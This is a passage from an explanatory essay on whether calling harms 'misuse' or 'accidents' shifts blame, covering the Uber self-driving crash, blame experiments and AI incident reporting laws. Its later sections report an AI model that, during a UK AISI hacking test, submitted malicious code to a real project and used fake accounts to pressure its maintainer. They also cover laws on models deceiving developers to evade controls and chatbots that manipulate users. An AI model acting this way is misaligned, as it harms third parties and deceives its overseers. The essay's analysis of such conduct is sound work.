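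The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track, where a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency, and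 both systems could run together.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, gave a less technical reason. They said engineers turned off the emergency brake because an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and the engineers were anxious to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. The two explanations overlap, since a car that keeps braking unnecessarily is both dangerous and embarrassing. The NTSB's is better documented because its investigators had the engineering data and spoke to the companies.

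Uber's staffing decisions are harder to blame on technical difficulty. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. So the managers knew that operators used their phones. Uber also had nobody whose sole job was to assess the safety of the tests. The NTSB cites a long line of research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable.

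The crash only partly fits the definition of an accident. Uber did not want its software to mistake a woman for a vehicle, but the delay and the gentle slowing worked as designed, Uber had deliberately disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Vasquez's use of her phone was misuse in the wider sense, since it broke Uber's rules. But Uber's phone ban, like the wellness company's terms of service, could protect people only if somebody enforced it.

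The NTSB published all this as a "Highway Accident Report", and that title did not stop the agency from listing Uber's failures at length, which supports Byrnes. But the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, understood the word the way Krueger does. He wrote in a concurring statement that the event "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". If the word can mislead someone whose agency uses it every day, warning the public about its technical meaning is unlikely to help much.

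### Who took the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, followed by Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failings of both the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" in Uber's safety culture, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

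In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds the NTSB's ranking of causes inexplicable. He writes that the agency explained that an operator who has completed the same route 72 times without trouble will inevitably lose vigilance, and then named her as the cause. His objection has force, but the NTSB chose as it did because it calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. The agency also disclaims any judgement of fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Still, few readers would know that the NTSB does not mean "probable cause" as blame when the sentence goes on to describe what one woman did wrong.

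The criminal case went further in the same direction. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked Sheila Polk, a prosecutor in another county, to decide on charges. Polk (2019) replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had been careful enough or only that a case against it would fail. She returned the file to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

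Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) describes the hearing. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only". The two sides never settled what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while a television show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB found that the show had streamed for the whole trip and that she kept looking down at where she had put her personal phone. If her lawyers were right, the distraction came at least partly from her employer.

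The word "accident" cannot explain why Uber escaped prosecution, because nobody involved in prosecuting Vasquez, the driver, thought an unintended death was beyond blame. A simpler explanation is that Vasquez was the last person who could have prevented the crash. It is much easier to explain to a jury that a driver was looking at a phone than how a staffing decision in October contributed to a death in March.

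The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Human supervisors can easily end up in this role. They may have nothing to do for hours and then a second or two in which to act, and afterwards others can point out that they did nothing.

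Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea. She had no say in the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the removal of the second operator. If she had relied on the car to warn her, she would have had a fifth of a second to react. But she did control where she looked, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26 seconds. An operator who watched the road but hesitated, trusting the car to brake, would be a much clearer example. Vasquez deserved some blame, so Elish's idea better explains why only she was prosecuted than why she was blamed at all.

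### Malfunctions that developers can foresee

Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, sees a risk of moral crumple zones in the way official reports describe AI failures. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warned of "unintended harm" from malfunctions and emphasised that serious harm can occur even when users mean none. Dobbe objects that this focuses on the wrong people. An ordinary user can't be expected to spot a flaw built into a model. Once experience has shown that a flaw leads to harm, its developers can foresee that harm, and they and whoever deploys the model become responsible for preventing it. Emphasising the user's innocent intentions can quietly shift that responsibility to the user, who has no means of preventing the harm.

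Strictly speaking, a harm can be unintended even if somebody foresaw it. The wellness company's managers didn't want anyone to end up in hospital, but hardly anyone would ask whether they did. Calling the harm "unintended" leaves out what they had read in the test results.

Dobbe's alternative, foreseeability, can be applied too broadly. Every developer of a language model can foresee that it will sometimes state falsehoods, but almost none can foresee which falsehood will hurt whom. If foreseeing the general kind of failure were enough for blame, all developers would be to blame for nearly every error, however careful they were. Dobbe might not object much to this, since he concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and prefers simpler, more specialised systems for safety-critical work.

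One of his own examples suggests a more precise test. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, and everyone involved knows it. Flying stays safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. On this view, a foreseeable error counts against a company when the company has put too few safeguards in place to catch it.

The NTSB judged Uber in much the same way. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes, including about pedestrians, and criticised Uber for removing or neglecting the protections that might have caught them: the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, the second operator and regular review of the cabin video. In the wellness case, a cap on conversation length would have been a similar protection.

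## What experiments show about wording and blame

Krueger argues that the word "accident" lowers blame. If so, people should blame a company less when a report of the same facts uses that word. Researchers can test this by describing one event to two groups in different words and asking each group who was at fault. Most of the experiments closest to this test concern road traffic, where safety campaigners have long objected to the word "accident".

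### News reports of road crashes

For *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues randomly gave 999 people one of three versions of a news article about a crash. The first focused on the pedestrian, as most crash reports do, the second focused on the driver, and the third added context about road deaths in general. In an excerpt published as Streetsblog California's *Op-Ed* (2019), the researchers report that people who read the driver-focused version blamed the driver more. Adding context slightly reduced blame on the driver and shifted blame to "other" factors. It also raised support for lower speeds, enforcement and better pedestrian infrastructure, and reduced support for an educational campaign.

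Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, a summary from Rutgers University, lists the choice between "accident" and "crash" as only one of several differences between the versions. The results therefore cannot show how much that choice mattered.

In *Language Matters* (2025), von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people. All read about a driver killing a pedestrian, then assigned shares of responsibility that added up to 100%.

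| Version of the article | Driver | Pedestrian | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording ("Pedestrian hit by car") | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Driver as the subject ("Driver hits pedestrian") | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| Driver as the subject, with context | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% |

Rewording the article moved between four and five percentage points of responsibility from the pedestrian to the driver. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readers' answers varied), but it changed which of the two men readers held more responsible on average.

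The version with context had a much larger effect, but it also contained new facts. Its readers learned that the street had no pedestrian crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and that the man was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy, while the other versions put him on the road "for as yet unknown reasons". It also left out the statement that the driver had overlooked him. Readers who blamed the driver more may have been responding sensibly to this evidence. The added facts may also explain why context raised blame on the driver in Germany but slightly lowered it in the American study.

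The German experiment is a poor test of the word "accident". The headline changed from *Unfall* (accident) to *Kollision*, but all three articles still called the scene an *Unfallstelle*, or accident site. The researchers then asked every group who was responsible for "the accident".

Readers' views on punishment and policy changed too, though not always in the expected direction. The share who wanted no penalty for the driver fell from 22.2% with the usual wording to 11.5% with context. Readers of the reworded article were somewhat more likely than readers of the usual one to want the driver's licence revoked, but proposed a shorter ban on average. Support for more police checks rose from 65.4% with the usual wording to 70.9% with context, while support for a campaign teaching pedestrians to cross safely fell from 52.5% to 47.6%.

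### What people understand by "accident"

For injury-prevention researcher Deborah Girasek's study *How members of the public interpret the word accident*, interviewers telephoned 943 American adults in 1996. When respondents heard "accident", 83% usually thought that the event could have been prevented, but 71% thought that it could not have been predicted. Only 26% thought of fate, and 94% took the word to mean that nobody had done it on purpose.

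These answers give some support to both sides of the argument over Krueger's post. Most respondents shared his sense that accidents are unpredictable, but if they also think accidents are preventable, they have reason to blame somebody, as his critics said people do. The two beliefs are compatible, because a person can know smoke alarms save lives without knowing whose house will burn down. But the survey had no questions about blame, and its examples were events such as falls, drownings and car crashes, with no mention of products a company had tested and sold. Only about 35% of eligible households took part.

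Two studies tested the effect of the word itself by swapping "accident" for "injury" in otherwise similar questions. *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word “Accident”?* (Girasek, 2023), a review of eleven studies from seven countries, reports that the swap made no difference to whether people thought the events were preventable. In one of the two, a survey of 404 parents, 87% agreed that most accidents are preventable. Girasek concludes that the campaign against the word rests more on conviction than on evidence. That is fair for beliefs about preventability, but the word could still make people more forgiving without changing those beliefs.

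In her earlier paper, Girasek also warned that if campaigners insist injuries are not accidents, people may start to blame the injured. She cites reports that the public often regards parents of drowned children as incompetent. In AI cases, dropping the word "accident" might likewise lead people to ask who could have prevented the harm and to blame the user, whose part is easiest to see.

### How grammar affects blame

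Sentence structure has a better-documented effect on blame than the noun. In the first of three experiments in Fausey and Boroditsky's *How much for a transitive?*, 236 Stanford students read about a Mrs Smith who starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Students who read the first version blamed her more, at 4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They also thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, 36% more than the other group.

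The wording still affected payment when students already knew how much an independent panel blamed Mrs Smith. It also affected payment in a third experiment, in which some people watched video of the 2004 Super Bowl show where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Among 589 people recruited online, those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 38.8% of the blame, compared with 30.5% among those who read that the bodice tore. The wording had much the same effect whether people watched the clip before reading, after reading or not at all.

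Companies often describe AI failures in the second way. OpenAI's acknowledgement that safety training "may degrade" in long conversations is worded like "the candle toppled". Saying that OpenAI released a model whose refusals weakened in long conversations would make the company the agent, as Mrs Smith was. But it would also add a fact about the release, whereas Fausey and Boroditsky described the same events in both versions. Their experiments also concerned clumsy or careless individuals, and people may judge companies differently.

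### Describing AI as though it were a person

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people assign responsibility differently after reading about AI in human terms. They analysed responses from 815 American participants. The four main groups read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, described in either human or mechanical terms. One text in human terms said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanical version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible for the harm in short scenarios.

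The researchers compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the results for all three parties favoured the hypothesis that human language made no difference. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the ranking of the developer but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

A fifth group of 97 people read alarming articles about AI catastrophe, to check that a single reading session could change opinions. The articles made them much more negative about AI's effect on society, but apparently did not change how they ranked users and developers for responsibility. The data were about five times as likely under no change as under a change for users, and about three times as likely for developers. The check therefore showed that one session could change general attitudes to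 AI, but not that the responsibility rankings could detect a shift. Rankings can also miss changes in blame, since a reader can blame a developer much less and still rank it first.

The categories were also blurred. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer the wrong opening hours. The restaurant is the deployer, but a participant could easily take it for the "user". More importantly, the reading material described AI in general, and the harms came in separate scenarios. The study therefore tested whether language about AI affects later judgements, not whether the description of a harm changes who gets blamed for it.

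### Misuse and unintended behaviour in the same story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) came closer to comparing misuse with accident. In four of its five studies, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts and takes the money. In the misuse version, a user orders it to do so. In another version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses the method. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

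About 50 people read each version. The user's average blame was about 87 when he ordered the hacking and 50 when he did not, while the AI's was 47 when he ordered it and 74 when he did not. The bank and its customers lost the money in both versions, so the difference came from who had chosen to do wrong. Still, 50 is a lot of blame for someone who asked an assistant to make money and never mentioned a crime.

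The two versions in this comparison differed in their facts as well as their description. Only the misuse version introduced the man as "a malicious user". That label alone might have led people to blame him a little more, but in this study its effect cannot be separated from that of the order he gave.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI, with about 80 people reading each version. In the misuse version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and it released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants blamed the malicious user more than the developer, but they still rated the developer's blame at about 78 in the misuse version, compared with 82 when the AI chose to hack. That difference was too small to be statistically significant.

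In those scenarios, the developer that knew of the danger always appeared beside a criminal user, and the one that skipped its tests always appeared beside an innocent one. The criminal user may have drawn some blame away from the developer that knew, so the similar ratings don't establish that people see no moral difference between ignoring test results (recklessness) and never running the tests (negligence). Testing that would require an experiment that varies the developer's knowledge and the user's motives separately.

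Including the developer also lowered participants' blame ratings for the user, particularly when he had asked only for money, and barely changed their ratings for the AI. Readers of a report that mentions only the user and the system may therefore blame the user more than they would if they knew what the company had done, whether or not the report uses the word "misuse".

Earlier research suggests that people also tend to call a harmful side effect intentional when the person who caused it knew it would happen. In a 2003 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and saying that he does not care. Of the people who read this story, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was a benefit to the environment, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Readers who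 know what a company expected may therefore reject the description "unintended" without any prompting. The chairman is an extreme case, though, because he was certain of the harm and announced his indifference, whereas the wellness company's managers knew only that their chatbot might fail.

### Where blame on the AI goes

An AI system cannot pay damages, so a court has to assign responsibility to people or companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintentional harm. Each read two cases and divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI. In the analysed responses, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

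Three participants acting as jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript first divided fault in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was removed from the division, one participant moved its whole share to the company. Another spread it in proportion to the existing shares, which raised the company's share to 47%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

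In 73% of the 97 responses that had put fault on the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user once the AI was off the list. That figure counts spreading the AI's share proportionally as a shift away from the company, although American courts commonly spread an absent party's share this way. Allowing for proportional spreading lowers the figure to 27%. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

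The result matters for the word "malfunction", which directs attention to the machine. If the word leads people to blame the AI, some of that blame could shift to the victim when the AI is no longer available to blame. Nguyen and colleagues tested only this shift, not the effect of the word, because every participant read the same wording.

People also disagree about responsibility when a chatbot's design is the problem. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one that used a manipulative tactic such as flattery or a hidden commercial bias. Some participants held companies and developers responsible, others named the model or the users, and many called the responsibility shared or unclear. The study is too small to show how common each view is, and it did not vary how the manipulation was described. Answers may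 also differ when surveys ask who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

### The effect of "misuse" and "accident" themselves

Nobody appears to have tested the words "misuse" and "accident" on an AI harm while keeping the facts the same, so their effect on blame is unknown. The closest experiments give little reason to expect a large effect among readers who know what the company did. Swapping "accident" for "injury" changed nothing that researchers measured, and rewording a whole crash report shifted the responsibility readers assigned by less than five points. Facts about the street, or about who ordered a bank robbery, had much larger effects. The labels might matter more on the first day of a scandal, when readers have little other information, but this is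 a guess.

The wellness case would be a reasonable way to test whether wording affects blame. Three groups could read the same account of the woman's fasting plan, under a headline that called the case "misuse", an "accident" or an "incident". Half of each group would be told that managers had seen refusals weaken in tests before the launch. If the headline changed how much readers blamed the company only when they had not been told about the tests, publishing test results would do more to correct the effect than banning either word.

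## Which harms companies must report, and which they disclose

If facts about a company's conduct affect blame more than the words "misuse" and "accident" do, it matters who can see those facts, and the company usually has them first. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, and American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about serious risks. Each duty depends on a definition, so an event outside that definition can go unreported however badly the company behaved.

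The wellness company in the invented case would not have to report to California, because that state's law covers much larger harms. The European definition might well cover a woman's hospitalization. Neither answer depends on whether she misused the chatbot or it malfunctioned.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents. (California does, contrary to claims that only the EU requires them.) Elsewhere, AI incidents may still come under older rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting duties mostly came from laws written for other purposes and applied to firms that regulators already supervised.

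### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those who train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings. One expresses concern that, unless developers use "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The legislature therefore distinguished misuse from accident without excusing developers from responsibility for either.

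Findings explain a law's purpose but create no duties. The duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
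- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

Helping someone make weapons usually involves misuse, and evading control is a malfunction. A crime that a model commits without supervision can be either. A thief might tell a model to rob a bank, or a model might rob one when its user had only asked it to make money, as in Carro and Lagnado's experiment.

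The definition leaves out a good deal of misuse and malfunction. The finding mentions hacking, but the definition covers a cyberattack only if no human meaningfully supervised it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to speed up its spying on critical infrastructure. A similar attack that caused $2 billion in damage would fall outside the second kind of catastrophic risk if hackers directed it closely enough, but would count if they started the model and left it to run unsupervised.

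Ordinary errors are a larger gap. Suppose a hospital lets a frontier model calculate drug doses, and a mistake in converting units kills 60 patients. The model did not help with weapons or evade anyone's control, and a pharmacist who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault. The malfunction would therefore probably not count as a catastrophic risk, even though it killed more than 50 people and the law's findings warn about malfunctions.

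Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds.

| Critical safety incident | What else the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or copies them out | A death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| The developer or user loses control of the model | A death or bodily injury results |
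| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

(Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

Only the last kind requires no actual harm to people or property, and it concerns a model acting against its developer. There is no equivalent for misuse, so if a developer read a log in which its model gave a would-be poisoner excellent advice, it would owe no report until harm resulted, and it might never learn that harm had occurred. Gomez and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails when there is little time to intervene and the developer can see the danger but not the resulting harm.

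The second kind raises a further difficulty because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. If nobody could have foreseen a disaster, a developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised. Read that way, the law would exempt the most surprising failures, which are among those regulators most need to hear about. The law also doesn't make clear whether an attack that could have killed hundreds but killed ten would count.

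A frontier developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It doesn't have to cover the results of earlier tests or whether a user broke the rules, so an official could read it without learning much about who was to blame.

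SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. These assessments would not normally include a test showing that refusals weaken in long conversations about food.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025, as part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. In AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which has the text as passed, a "safety incident" is either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four other events. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons or through seriously criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The other four events were:

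- a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested
- the theft, malicious use or escape of a model's weights, or similar breaches
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorized use of a model

Each of these counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That condition excluded most violations of terms of service. A student who used a chatbot to cheat in an exam might be an unauthorized user, but the cheating would not be evidence of such a risk.

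"Unauthorized use" is misuse in the wider sense, and unrequested behaviour is close to what most people mean by an AI accident. New York had therefore put both on its list of reportable events, and developers would have had to report either before anyone was hurt. Officials would also have learned something about the company's own safeguards from reports of failed controls, and neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes those safeguards.

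Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and negotiated changes with lawmakers. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole list with California's four critical safety incidents and removed a clause on harm by intervening human actors. The new findings follow California's closely but warn only of "catastrophic risks" and omit malicious uses and malfunctions. The omission does not change companies' duties, because the two states' definitions are the same.

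New York kept a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

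There is a reasonable case for the narrower list. Companies that operate in both states can use one definition, and officials won't have to sort through reports of events that may not be important. "Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" is also vague enough that two honest companies might have reported very different numbers of incidents. But the final list gives New York almost none of the early warning of misuse that the original would have provided. The state's new AI office can consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, which could restore some of what lawmakers removed.

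Both versions preserve a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. A company can therefore report an incident and still blame the user for it later in court.

### Definitions based on the outcome in the EU and at the OECD

The EU's AI Act starts from what happened to people and property. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote Article 3(49), under which an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it causes, even indirectly, one of four results:

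- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers an "incident" as well as a "malfunctioning", so it does not seem to require that the system failed. A serious incident could also come from misuse or from a system that worked as its deployer intended.

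The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. Its list of harms resembles the EU's but also includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and it mostly omits the word "serious". An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not is a "hazard". The OECD's definition does not require anyone to report incidents, but it influences laws that do. The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align with the OECD's framework where possible.

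Two reporting duties use the EU definition. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses such as deciding who receives public benefits. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report to the EU's AI Office, but the article sets no fixed deadline.

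Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. An amendment then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so companies are unlikely to file many reports under it before then. The separate duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

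Leaving intent out of the definition lets a company report an incident before it knows whether the cause was misuse or malfunction. If it had to decide that first, it would have a reason to delay and an incentive to choose the answer that suited it. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 factors that might determine when an AI incident deserves international attention, and rejected the intent of the people involved as unnecessary and rarely knowable in the first days. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which countries report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate.

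The disadvantage is that someone usually has to be harmed first. Neither the EU nor the OECD counts a near miss as an incident. Aviation investigators, by contrast, examine near misses under a principle of not assigning blame.

### Five events under the four definitions

The table shows whether each of five events meets the definitions. The answers are readings of the texts, since courts and regulators have barely begun to interpret them. Even if an event meets a definition, the company may not have to report it, because the duty may not apply to its product.

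| Event | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | RAISE Act as passed | EU "serious incident" | OECD "incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot user dies by suicide | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the chatbot helped lead to the death | Yes, on the same condition |
| A model gives expert help with a weapon, but nobody is hurt | No | Probably | No | No, but it is a hazard |
| A model attacks a real software project during a test | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Probably only a hazard |
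| A benefits system wrongly denies claims | No | No | Yes, if the denials breach EU protections of fundamental rights | Yes, if they violate rights or cause another listed harm |
| Synthetic content floods the internet | No | No | Probably not as a whole | Possibly |

California's law probably doesn't require companies to report a user's suicide. A single death is enough for two of the four types of incident they must report, but one type requires tampering with the model's weights and the other requires a loss of control, which the law doesn't define. A chatbot that keeps a distressed teenager talking because its instructions tell it to is under its developer's control. Lawyers might call it a loss of control when a model breaks its instructions, as one allegedly did in some of Adam Raine's conversations, but that would stretch the phrase. The RAISE Act as passed would not have required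 a report either, because one suicide is hardly evidence that 100 people are in danger.

The EU definition covers a single death, whether or not the user broke the terms of service. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so any report would probably come under Article 55. But OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and a company that takes this view may conclude that it has nothing to report.

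Suppose police arrest a man before he can use a poison that a model helped him design. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists this kind of expert help first, but the case is not a critical safety incident because nobody was harmed. The RAISE Act as passed would probably have required a report, because he used the model without authorisation and its safeguards failed in a way that showed a risk of mass harm. The EU and OECD definitions both require actual harm.

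In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that during testing the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and it says that no harm resulted. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems or people across ten test runs.

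California's fourth kind of incident comes closest to covering this case, because the model used deception and that category doesn't require an injury. But the model deceived the maintainer of a software project, while the law covers deception of the developer aimed at getting around its controls. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), but the statute's wording still doesn't seem to cover it. The exception for tests might not apply, since the institute designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception of Anthropic.

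The RAISE Act as passed would have fit the incident better, because no user had requested the attack on a stranger's project. It is debatable whether the attack demonstrated an increased risk of mass harm, but a model attacking real targets during a hacking test is some evidence of it. The public learned about the incident because the institute and Anthropic published accounts. A less forthcoming company might have kept a similar event secret without breaking any reporting law.

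A government system that denies thousands of valid benefit claims may not contain a frontier model, and California's list of conduct does not include wrongful denial. The EU and OECD definitions both include breaches of rights, so they can cover these denials even if the software worked as intended and correctly applied a harsh rule that officials had written.

Proving the breach may be hard. Gomez and colleagues point out that before a company can use this part of the EU definition, somebody has to list the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of infringement that show up in data. An isolated mistake in one family's payment probably wouldn't qualify, but denials that fell mainly on one ethnic group would be a much stronger case. The benefits office is the deployer here, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that Article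 26 requires a deployer to inform the provider and the authorities when it identifies a serious incident, so a claimant who suspects a problem must first persuade the office to look.

A flood of synthetic content fits poorly under California's law, which requires a single incident, because it consists of millions of separate acts, most of them trivial and many of them lawful. Gomez and colleagues report that during the Grok scandal, the chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak. One of those images could violate a woman's rights under European law, but the EU definition has no working method for adding the images together. The OECD's definition fits better because it includes a "series of events" and "harm to communities". But if the flood consists of dull articles that make search results less useful, it would be hard to say who was harmed.

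### Harms that build up gradually

Reporting laws work best for harms that happen to particular people on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental-health emergency such as psychosis or mania. If any harm required a report, the company would have to report continuously, and officials would soon stop reading the reports.

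Harms are also hard to count. For a case study, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two cases, but the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of them summarised many conversations.

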